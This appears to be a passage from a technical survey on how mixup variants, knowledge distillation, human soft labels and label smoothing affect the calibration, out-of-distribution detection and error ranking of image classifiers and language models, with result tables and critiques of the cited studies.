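RankMixup, which Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, introduced, uses hard labels for classification and uses the blends only to put confidences in order. Let $\hat p$ be the top probability for an original image and $\tilde p$ that for a blend containing it. The simpler version adds the loss

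$$\max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat p + m)$$

which is zero once the original is more confident by at least a margin $m$. A second version compares several blends and rewards higher confidence for those with a more dominant image. Both versions order images by how strongly they are blended, and this need not put a network's real mistakes below its right answers.

Wang and colleagues instead recover separate outputs for the two original images. If the logits $f_1$ and $f_2$ of two blends with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were exact averages of the original logits, the first image's logits would be

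$$f_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)f_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

The network can then learn from the ordinary hard label of each image. They call this mixup inference in training, or MIT.

Bouniot and colleagues keep mixed labels but adjust the mixing to each pair of images. They found that when two images were far apart, a network was less likely to assign their blend to either of the original classes, which makes the mixed label less trustworthy. Mixing only the closer half of the pairs in each batch also gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant half. Their method, Similarity Kernel Mixup, therefore draws the weight for each pair from a Beta$(\tau,\tau)$ distribution with

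$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d-1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right)$$

where $\bar d$ is the squared distance between the images' embeddings divided by the batch average. At their usual settings, $\tau_{\max}=1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}}=0.25$, a pair at $\bar d=0.8$ has $\tau\approx5$ and is usually blended almost evenly. At $\bar d=1.2$, $\tau$ is about 0.2 and one image usually dominates.

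RegMixup adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unmixed images. The table compares the methods on a 101-layer network, giving expected calibration error (ECE) in percent before and after temperature scaling.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 4.30 → 0.58 | 14.33 → 1.82 | 4.03 → 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20 → 1.47 | 5.77 → 2.58 | 5.49 → 1.93 |
| Manifold Mixup | 2.13 → 1.57 | 5.34 → 3.07 | 6.56 → 2.11 |
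| RegMixup | 1.64 → 1.27 | 6.72 → 2.66 | 10.19 → 0.84 |
| RankMixup | 2.87 → 0.70 | 11.69 → 2.12 | 13.85 → 1.48 |
| MIT | 2.30 → 0.93 | 9.55 → 2.39 | 7.86 → 1.52 |
| Similarity Kernel Mixup | 2.20 → 0.47 | 2.23 → 1.11 | 3.04 → 1.06 |

After scaling, ordinary mixup was again worse than hard targets on all three datasets. RankMixup and MIT reduced this disadvantage but still did worse than hard targets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Similarity Kernel Mixup did better than hard targets on all three datasets and was also more accurate, so soft labels don't always make a network harder to calibrate.

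These ECE figures don't show whether any variant restores the ranking of errors. For a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, the Brier score, which also depends on ranking, improved from 0.396 with hard targets to 0.335 with light mixup and 0.313 with Similarity Kernel Mixup. But accuracy also rose, from 73.5% to 76.0% and 78.1%, and fewer errors lower the Brier score even if the ranking stays the same.

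## Soft labels from teacher models and human annotators

A teacher model or a group of annotators can give a softer target to a blurred photograph than to a clear one, whereas label smoothing softens both targets equally. If the softer targets fall on the images a network is likely to get wrong, training should lower its confidence most on those images, and need not make that confidence worse at ranking errors below correct predictions.

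The gradient shows when this works. Suppose a soft label gives class $k$ the probability $t_k$ and has weight $\beta$ in the loss, with the remaining $1-\beta$ on an ordinary hard label. If $q_k$ is again the true probability of the class, the average gradient for its logit is

$$p_k - \big[(1-\beta)\,q_k + \beta\,t_k\big]$$

Compared with hard targets alone, the soft label adds

$$\beta\,(q_k - t_k)$$

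Label smoothing sets $t_k = 1/K$, which pushes the largest logit down hardest on inputs where the prediction is most likely to be right. A soft label that equals the true probabilities adds nothing on average and only removes noise, because the network trains on 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog instead of one randomly drawn label. If an overconfident teacher outputs 0.9 for cat when the true probability is 0.4, the extra term is $-0.5\beta$, which pushes the cat logit up on an image where the network should be uncertain.

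### Softness that differs by example

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student have the same architecture. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, treat it as label smoothing with a different target for each example. They apply the temperature only to the teacher, so the student learns to copy the softened probabilities. With teacher logits of (5, 3, 0) and a temperature of 2, a student that matches its targets exactly has logit gaps of 1 and 2.5, whereas the method of Hinton and colleagues would give it the teacher's gaps of 2 and 5. As the temperature rises, the teacher's output approaches the uniform distribution and the loss becomes that of label smoothing.

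Zhang and Sabuncu describe a teacher by two quantities. Average entropy, the mean of $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ over the teacher's outputs, measures its overall uncertainty. Confidence diversity measures how much the probability of the correct class varies from image to image. With label smoothing, that probability is the same for every image. When they raised the temperature of a CIFAR-100 teacher, average entropy kept rising, but confidence diversity levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5. The student's accuracy stopped improving at about the same temperature.

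They then compared the methods at equal average softness on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a dataset of bird species. They chose each teacher's temperature so that the correct class had an average target of about 0.85, and set label smoothing to match. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison, and its ECE was generally much lower.

Beta smoothing, which uses no teacher, helps to explain the difference. It ranks the images in each batch by a running average of the network's own confidence and gives softer targets to the less confident ones. The wrong classes still share the remaining probability equally, so the targets contain no information about which classes resemble each other. Beta smoothing was still more accurate than label smoothing in all but one comparison, and better calibrated, so varying the softness with an image's apparent difficulty seems to help by itself. Zhang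 and Sabuncu measured the accuracy and calibration of the outputs, but not how well the outputs ranked errors.

### Distillation compared with label smoothing

Yuan and colleagues argued in 2020 that distillation is a form of label smoothing. They pointed out that both methods add a term of the same form to the ordinary loss, and that even poorly trained teachers can improve a student. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, writes the two losses as

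$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,D_{KL}(u\,\|\,p), \qquad (1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,D_{KL}(p^t\,\|\,p)$$

where $u$ is the uniform distribution, $p^t$ is the teacher's output, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far $p$ is from each of them. No distribution has a higher entropy than $u$, so label smoothing always pulls the student towards greater uncertainty. A teacher's output can have a higher or a lower entropy than the student would reach without it, so distillation can pull either way.

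Sultan tested this on four text classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark: deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The student was DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. The table gives the average entropy of its output on test data.

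| Training of DistilBERT | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.110 | 0.270 |
| Label smoothing | 0.690 | 0.675 | 0.445 | 0.810 |
| Distilled from BERT | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.059 | 0.189 |
| Distilled from another DistilBERT | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.276 |

Students of the larger teacher were more confident than models trained on hard targets on all four tasks, and self-distillation also increased confidence on three. When Sultan reversed the roles and distilled DistilBERT into BERT, entropy rose on three tasks, though far less than with label smoothing. BERT trained on hard targets is more confident than DistilBERT, so the student's confidence generally followed the teacher's.

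The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends on the settings. Sultan chose the smoothing strength by validation accuracy from values between 0.1 and 0.9. On MRPC, the smoothed model's entropy was 0.690, almost the two-class maximum of $\ln 2$ (0.693), so its outputs were close to an even split. A typical strength of 0.1 would have raised entropy much less. Sultan also trained once per setting and used a distillation temperature of 1, though choosing the temperature by validation did not change the pattern.

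Lower entropy doesn't mean better calibration. For two classes, an average entropy of 0.055 requires an average confidence of at least 96%. BERT's student was right on only 82.0% of the MRPC test pairs, so its ECE must have been at least 14 percentage points. The smoothed model was underconfident, with an average confidence of at most 54% and an accuracy of 80.3%. Average entropy also doesn't show whether either model was less confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

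Label smoothing is a limiting case of distillation, but distillation's usual effect on confidence can be the opposite of label smoothing's. How a soft label affects a student depends more on the teacher's probabilities than on the name of the method.

### Out-of-distribution detection

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, compared how the two methods affect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is how well a network's output separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained 40-layer wide residual networks on SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Label smoothing worsened OOD detection at every strength they tried, and more so at higher strengths. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC fell sharply once smoothing exceeded the strength that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). A developer who tuned smoothing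 only for calibration would not have noticed the damage below that strength.

Lee and Cheon explain this by comparing label smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that fine-tunes a network to output a uniform distribution on unfamiliar images:

$$H(y,p_{\text{in}}) + \gamma\,H(u,p_{\text{out}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the output for a familiar image, $p_{\text{out}}$ the output for an unfamiliar one, and $\gamma$ a weight. Label smoothing applies the same uniform target to familiar images, so it trains the network to treat them partly as outliers. This explains why confidence falls on familiar images, but not why AUROC falls, since that happens only if confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't fall with it.

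Distilled students, by contrast, had AUROCs similar to their teachers' when the two shared an architecture, whichever dataset supplied the unfamiliar images. When Lee and Cheon improved some teachers with outlier exposure, the students improved too, although they trained only on familiar images with the teacher's soft labels. The table shows AUROC for a teacher fine-tuned with Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, and for two students, one with the teacher's architecture and the other a densely connected network with half as many parameters.

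| Unfamiliar images | Teacher | Wide residual student | Densely connected student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.8428 | 0.9095 | 0.9330 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.9516 | 0.9603 | 0.9661 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.9419 | 0.9450 | 0.9419 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.9999 | 0.9978 | 0.9983 |

The teacher's probabilities for familiar images evidently contained enough information for the students to reproduce its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. One possible reason is that outlier exposure makes a teacher less sure of familiar images that resemble the outliers, and the student learns these differences in confidence. This explanation doesn't account for both students doing better than their teacher on handwritten digits.

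The students also recovered the accuracy lost with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6% with outlier exposure, then rose to 76.8% in the student. ECE rose from 12.1% to 14.8% with outlier exposure, then fell to 10.6% in the student.

All these figures are output scores, so they do not show whether a student's hidden layers separate familiar from unfamiliar images as its teacher's do. They also do not show that students inherit error ranking, which can get worse as OOD detection improves.

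### How calibration and uncertainty pass to the student

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 CIFAR-100 teachers into each of two student architectures. A teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did, explaining 92% and 90% of the variance for the two architectures, compared with 68% and 56%. They measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, which covers the probabilities of all classes and uses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

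Kim and colleagues then divided the teacher's logits by an additional temperature of 1.5 before ordinary distillation. The table gives ECE and accuracy in percent, without and with this correction.

| Teacher → student | Teacher ECE | Student ECE | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-layer residual → ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 → 2.9 | 16.9 → 8.7 | 72.7 → 73.7 |
| 40-layer wide residual → 16-layer wide residual | 11.2 → 3.0 | 11.1 → 3.6 | 75.3 → 75.9 |

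Correcting the teacher made both students better calibrated. But a student that copied the corrected teacher exactly would have the original teacher's logits divided by 1.5. A developer could get the same effect by applying temperature scaling to the student after training, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the two methods. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the softer labels taught the students something beyond smaller logits.

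The correction also gave some reason to doubt that calibration was the cause. In the ShuffleNet pair, it lowered the teacher's ECE but made the teacher underconfident, which raised its adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131. The student still improved. Kim and colleagues found that somewhat underconfident teachers generally worked well, and suggest that these teachers balance the hard labels in the loss. Overconfidence may therefore matter more than calibration error in general.

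In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distinguish the uncertainty in one student's output from the variation between students trained separately. In linear regression, if a teacher's answers contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance between students is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Averaging $k$ answers for each input divides the variance between students by $k$. A soft label made from many votes or samples similarly reduces this variance compared with a single draw.

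For classification, Cui and Pei gave students only the teacher's top class as a hard label. On handwritten digits, students had about the same output entropy as their teachers, on both correctly classified and misclassified examples. The pattern was similar on four other datasets. They conclude that the students largely preserve the teacher's uncertainty, but a hard label doesn't record how uncertain the teacher was about that example. The similarity more likely arises because the same examples are difficult for similar models trained on similar data.

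Distillation can lose more information about uncertainty in language models, because a question has many possible answers and training often uses only one. When Cui and Pei distilled a small language model from one sampled answer per question, the variability of its answers was only weakly related to the teacher's, with an $R^2$ of 0.071. Using five answers raised this to 0.138, and weighting them by their estimated variance raised it to 0.152. Fine-tuning without distillation reached 0.151, so the extra answers mainly recovered what distilling from one answer had lost.

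### Distillation on blended images

A teacher trained only on ordinary images may be a poor source of labels for blended ones. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* with four teachers fine-tuned without mixup. They gave each blend $\tilde{x}$ to the teacher and trained a small convolutional student to match its output. On the CIFAR datasets, the student received no other labels.

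Medina and colleagues measured how far the teacher's output for a blend departs from the corresponding average of its outputs for the two original images:

$$L(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\lambda\,p^t(x_i)+(1-\lambda)\,p^t(x_j)\,\big\|\,p^t(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

Medina and colleagues then divided $L(\lambda)$ by the entropy of the teacher's output on the blend. For two of the CIFAR-100 teachers, this ratio stayed above 1 throughout the middle range of blends. The researchers interpret this to mean that the signal mostly reflects the teacher's confusion about inputs it never trained on, rather than how classes resemble each other.

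The ratio is not a share of the entropy and can be very large when the teacher is confident, so "confusion" is not quite the right word for it. For example, suppose a teacher is sure about a cat image and a dog image, so that the average of its two outputs is 0.5 for each class. If it gives an even blend of the images 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog, the divergence is 1.61 and the entropy is 0.056, so the ratio is about 29. A ratio above 1 can therefore come from a teacher that confidently chooses one of the two images. This fits the observation that the least confident teacher had a ratio close to 1.

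The students did well despite these labels. The table compares ordinary distillation with distillation on blends for CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 2. Each cell gives accuracy, average confidence and ECE, in percent.

| Teacher | Teacher's own output | Student, ordinary images | Student, blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2 / 91.9 / 0.5 | 82.8 / 86.4 / 4.0 | 86.3 / 87.5 / 2.0 |
| Vision transformer | 91.5 / 92.7 / 1.7 | 82.8 / 87.4 / 4.8 | 85.8 / 88.8 / 3.2 |
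| 152-layer residual | 82.6 / 88.7 / 6.2 | 82.0 / 88.0 / 6.1 | 84.1 / 88.9 / 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0 / 79.1 / 2.9 | 79.6 / 76.6 / 3.1 | 81.1 / 77.5 / 3.6 |

Blending made three of the four students less overconfident because their accuracy rose by two to three and a half points, while their average confidence rose by only about one. Ordinary mixup, by contrast, reduces overconfidence mainly by lowering the top probability. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the one clearly underconfident teacher, produced underconfident students with both methods, and blending slightly worsened their calibration. A student's calibration error seems to match its teacher's more reliably in direction than in size.

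On blends, students also changed their predictions more gradually than their teachers. The KL divergence between teacher and student was 0.04 to 0.07 on ordinary images, but 0.22 to 0.82 on blends. Medina and colleagues take this as evidence that students learn a regularity their teachers lack. A simpler possibility is that a small network can't reproduce the abrupt changes of a much larger one, and smooths them out. Under either explanation, it's unclear whether the smoother outputs rank errors better.

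### Labels from human annotators

Annotators' votes can show that an image is ambiguous without introducing a model's bias. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and published the resulting label distributions as CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight convolutional architectures on these images, with either the original hard labels or the human distributions, and tested them on other data.

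Human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5 on the 50,000 images of the usual CIFAR-10 training set. The gains were larger on less similar images. On photographs from related but different categories, such as zebras labelled as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

Networks trained on human labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which is the pattern example-specific labels should produce. But these two averages don't determine AUROC, because a few very confident mistakes could still rank above most right answers even if the average confidence of errors fell.

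In a further experiment, Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10 with different labels, to separate the softness of the labels from the information in them. The table shows cross-entropy for two of the architectures, measured against either the human distributions or the hard labels.

| Fine-tuning labels | VGG, human | VGG, hard | DenseNet, human | DenseNet, hard |
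|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Average human distribution of each category | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Human distribution of each image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Hard labels drawn from each image's distribution | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The category averages show that people often confuse cats with dogs, but not which cats look like dogs. Adding this information about individual images brought the outputs closer to human judgment, but they fit the hard labels slightly worse than after fine-tuning on hard labels alone.

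Hard labels drawn at random from the votes worked about as well as soft ones, as expected, since the two give the same loss on average. Replacing the votes with the majority choice, however, removes the annotators' doubt from the training data. If seven annotators see a happy face and three see a surprised one, the majority label is always "happy", while a random draw is "surprised" 30% of the time.

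Collecting new votes can also correct wrong labels, which might explain some of the benefit of soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of corrected labels from the effect of softness using handwritten digits from MNIST and synthetic digits generated to be ambiguous. An average of six annotators per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit. Their majority choice differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones.

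Pavlovic and colleagues trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the results on images where annotators disagreed were:

| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST KL divergence | Synthetic accuracy | Synthetic KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
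| New soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Accuracy here is how often the model's prediction matches the annotators' majority label, and KL divergence measures how far its predicted distribution is from their full label distribution. Soft labels improved both more than relabelling did. On images where annotators agreed, LeNet's KL divergence was almost the same with majority and soft labels, so the benefit was mostly on images where they disagreed.

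The original labels of the synthetic digits came from a model, and the confidence of networks trained on them barely reflected human doubt. In a network with two hidden layers, the rank correlation between confidence and the share of annotators who answered "unsure" was −0.10 with these labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.72 with soft labels. Part of this difference is expected, because the soft labels come from the same annotators. But the result shows that a model's probabilities can't simply replace human votes, at least when the labels are generated this way.

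Pavlovic and colleagues suggest, from a few examples, that human labels may avoid the harm that label smoothing does to selective classification. Their figures don't test this, because annotators' votes won't soften the target for a digit that people find easy but the network gets wrong. Like Peterson and colleagues, they measured output probabilities, not internal representations.

### A student's hidden states

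Matching a teacher's outputs only partly constrains a student's hidden states. A student that reproduced the teacher's probabilities exactly on every input would have the same logit gaps and make the same errors. Those gaps are linear functions of the student's penultimate layer, so a linear probe there could do at least as well as one on the teacher's logits. But if the teacher's hidden states contain evidence that doesn't reach its logits, the student could lose that evidence without any increase in the distillation loss.

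Real students also make mistakes that their teachers don't. The ConvNeXt-Large teacher classified 92.2% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly and its student 86.3%, so on at least 5.9% of the images the teacher was right and the student was wrong. The teacher's output favours the correct class on these images, so reproducing the teacher's uncertainty can't be enough to reveal the student's errors. A probe would have to find evidence that arises in the student's own layers.

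Wang (2026) argues in the position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that distillation matches only what the training loss measures, and that two models can agree on this while differing in calibration, robustness or internal structure. Wang cites methods that researchers developed to match intermediate layers or attention patterns as well, since matching outputs may not preserve them. Wang also reviews studies in which students unevenly inherited some properties, such as which part of an image a network relies on. The paper contains no new measurements of hidden states.

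Medina and colleagues examined the penultimate layer, but only in plots. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, for five similar CIFAR-100 classes: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Students trained on blends formed well-structured clusters when the teacher had trained without mixup, but when it had trained with mixup, the clusters matched the classes less well and accuracy fell. Kim and colleagues found that mixup-trained teachers improved students in ordinary distillation, so the damage may come from combining softened teachers with blended inputs. The loss of information in smoothed teachers, described earlier, is another reason to expect the targets a teacher was trained on to affect what a student can learn.

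These plots show how well the classes separate, not how well right answers separate from wrong ones, and t-SNE distorts distances. None of the distillation experiments described here included a correctness probe on a student. A direct test would fit such probes to three groups of students with similar accuracy, one trained on hard labels, one on a teacher's outputs, and one on both the teacher's outputs and its hidden states. If matching the hidden states improved the probe's AUROC but not that of the output scores, ordinary distillation would be losing evidence of correctness that is in the teacher's hidden states but not in its logits.

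## Soft targets in language-model training

At each step of a training text, a language model gets one hard target, the token that comes next. Often several tokens could have followed. If "The student did well in" is followed by "physics" 60% of the time and "maths" 40%, the hard targets average to 0.6 and 0.4, just as hard labels drawn at random from annotators' votes do. Developers also train on most pretraining text only once or a few times, so a model has less chance to memorise individual targets than an image network trained for hundreds of passes. Hard targets should therefore cause less overconfidence here than in image classification.

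Label smoothing also works differently with so many classes. Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so smoothing of 0.1 gives each token about 0.0000004. In the example, the average target becomes 0.54 for "physics" and 0.36 for "maths", the same ratio as before. The remaining tenth goes almost entirely to tokens that no writer would use there. A teacher model's output, by contrast, can put 0.6 on "physics" and 0.4 on "maths" every time, so its targets vary less. In their review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this lower variance as an advantage of soft labels.

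Gemma2-2B's last hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, far too few for its tokens to form the evenly spaced clusters of a smoothed image classifier, but they can approximate that arrangement. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The ideal logit gap for this vocabulary is about 14.7, so random class templates would make the wrong logits differ by only about 0.3. Real templates are not random, because tokens with related meanings tend to share directions, and smoothing discourages this sharing.

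A language model's uncertainty about the next token also combines uncertainty about the facts and about the wording. A model that always answers that the capital of France is Paris may still split its probability between starting with "Paris" and "The". Training on a soft target that matches this split does not teach the model how likely its answer is to be wrong.

### Pretraining by distillation

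Hard targets produce good calibration when a model learns from enough ordinary text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teacher models of seven sizes with hard targets and measured how often the most probable next token was the one that followed. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.4% and 0.6% for every teacher.

They then trained students with 198 million parameters on either the teacher's full distribution or only its most probable token. Students trained on the full distribution were well calibrated against real text, while those trained on the top token were overconfident. Longer training lowered the calibration error with the full distribution and raised it with the top token.

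The teacher's top token is a biased target. In the earlier example it is always "physics", so a student that fits it perfectly gives "physics" a probability of 1 instead of 0.6. The majority choice of several annotators is biased in the same way. The results reversed when calibration was measured against the teacher's top token instead of real text. Students trained on the top token were then well calibrated, and students trained on the full distribution were underconfident.

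This study is the closest comparison of hard and soft targets in language-model pretraining, but it doesn't show that hard targets cause overconfidence. The teachers had hard targets too, and were well calibrated because the tokens in real text are draws from the true distribution. Students trained on tokens sampled from the teacher's distribution would have hard targets without the bias, and by this reasoning they should be about as well calibrated as students trained on the full distribution. The study also measured only output probabilities, and it counted a prediction as right if it matched the next token, which is different from answering a question correctly.

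Busbridge and colleagues found that a distillation temperature of 1 gave the best students at every size. Temperatures above 3 flattened the differences between tokens, and temperatures below 1 concentrated the target on the top token. Hinton and colleagues had needed higher temperatures because their teachers put nearly all the probability on one class. In text, several next tokens are often plausible, and according to Busbridge and colleagues, the student learns most from the teacher's original probabilities for them.

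Developers often can't store the whole soft target. With a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, one target takes about 129 kilobytes, and Busbridge and colleagues estimate that storing targets for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens would take 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most probable tokens raised the student's validation loss by 0.11. Giving the real next token 30% of the weight in the loss reduced this increase to less than 0.01. *FIRST* (2024) keeps only five tokens and recalibrates their probabilities before distillation, because fine-tuned teachers can be miscalibrated.

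### Distillation against hallucination

Some researchers hope that soft targets will also reduce hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue that hard targets teach a model to dismiss reasonable alternatives, which leads to confident mistakes. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a general set of instructions and responses. They combined the hard target with the output of a larger teacher from the same family and tried several weightings of the two.

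They then had the models summarise news articles and used a classifier to judge whether each article supported its summary. The table gives the classifier's score for summaries of BBC articles, in percent, and its standard deviation across runs that used different learning rates and batch sizes.

| Model | Hard targets only | With teacher, largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 76.2 ± 1.5 |
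| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.2 ± 1.3 | 80.9 ± 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.0 ± 0.9 | 77.6 ± 0.5 |

The gains are small but consistent. Results were less favourable on a second measure, which tracks how much a model attends to the article. On the same articles, it rose from 71.6% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5 but fell from 91.2% to 89.7% for Llama 2.

Softness is only one possible reason for the improvement. The teachers were two to nine times as large as the students, and a student might summarise more faithfully because it imitates a better model. For Llama 2, the training data also included teacher-written responses. Fine-tuning a student on tokens sampled from the teacher would help separate the benefit of a better teacher from the benefit of soft labels. The main results include no measure of calibration or error ranking, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes became easier to detect.

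An earlier study, *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2022), did measure calibration. It used the teacher to detect when a student was miscalibrated and switched between the teacher's output and the training data accordingly. This significantly lowered calibration error in text generation.

### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good responses, and its calibration often gets worse. Few developers report how much worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included calibration results.

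*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compares open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The tuned versions were visibly overconfident, even though their developers had used different tuning data. Huang and colleagues then tuned models themselves on three datasets, with hard targets and with label smoothing of 0.1. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

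| Tuning data | Mistral-7B, hard → smoothed | Llama3-8B, hard → smoothed | Gemma2-2B, hard → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Smoothing also lowered the ECE in every comparison on the HellaSwag and ARC-Easy benchmarks. The HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after tuning on Alpaca are identical, so that pair of results is doubtful.

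The smoothed target itself can't explain gains of this size. In the usual MMLU evaluation, a model's confidence is the probability of its chosen letter relative to the other three. Smoothing allows a logit gap of 14.7 between the right token and any other, and a gap of 5 is enough for 98% confidence among four letters. The gains probably come from how training proceeds. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.95 and its main rival 0.04. With a hard target, the gradients widen the gap between their logits at a rate of 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. With smoothing, the gradient on the right token's logit changes sign, and the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.01. Smoothing can therefore keep the gaps moderate during a short period of fine-tuning, even though the target allows a very large gap. Any effect on the answer letters is also indirect, because the tuning data consist mainly of ordinary responses.

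Smoothing helped less in smaller Llama 3 models tuned on the same data. The benefit was clear with 8 billion parameters, weaker with 3 billion and weakest with 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a minimum level of uncertainty in a model's output, which depends on the sizes of the vocabulary and the last hidden state.

### The entropy bound

Let $D$ be the number of activations in the last hidden state and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If no activation exceeds $\sigma_h$ in absolute value, the hidden state has a length of at most $\sigma_h\sqrt{D}$. The final linear layer stretches a vector by at most a factor $\sigma_C$, so the vector of $V$ logits has a length of at most $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho=\sigma_C\sigma_h$.

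For a given length, the output has the lowest entropy when one logit is high and all the others are equal. The gap between them is then

$$g = \rho\sqrt{\frac{DV}{V-1}} \approx \rho\sqrt{D}$$

and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of any output of the model satisfies

$$\mathcal{H} \ \ge\ \ln\!\big(1+(V-1)e^{-g}\big) + \frac{(V-1)\,g\,e^{-g}}{1+(V-1)e^{-g}}$$

This limit rises with vocabulary size, because a tiny probability per token adds up over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and falls with hidden-state size, because the possible gap grows with $\sqrt{D}$. The next table shows the effect for an illustrative value of $\rho=0.3$.

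| Vocabulary | Hidden size | Largest gap | Lowest entropy | Highest top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 2,048 | 13.6 | 0.57 | 0.961 |
| 256,000 | 2,048 | 13.6 | 3.61 | 0.755 |
| 256,000 | 4,096 | 19.2 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

According to Huang and colleagues, a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its output enough to become very overconfident. Smoothing only reduces confidence, so it has little to correct in such a model.

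The theorem is sound, but it matters only if $\rho$ is small. At $\rho=1$, the lowest entropy in the middle row of the table is practically zero. Huang and colleagues report no measured value of $\rho$, but a simple check doesn't require one. If a small model ever gives a single token a probability of 0.999, the bound isn't what limits its confidence. Text often contains tokens this predictable, such as the second half of a familiar name.

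Gemma2-2B fits the theory poorly. It has a small hidden state and the largest vocabulary in the comparison, yet it was by far the most overconfident model after hard-target tuning. On Tulu3, its accuracy was 53.3% and its ECE was 0.341, which implies an average confidence of about 87% if it was overconfident throughout. It also gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, a step in Gemma 2 that squeezes the logits into a fixed range, and they suggest that this step lowers the entropy limit. But soft-capping makes logits smaller, which raises the limit.

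A second possible explanation is pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama-3.2-1B pretrained it on the outputs of a teacher with 70 billion parameters. This might make a small model less overconfident for reasons unrelated to its vocabulary. Under either explanation, smoothing improves calibration to the extent that a model is overconfident, as mixup did for image networks.

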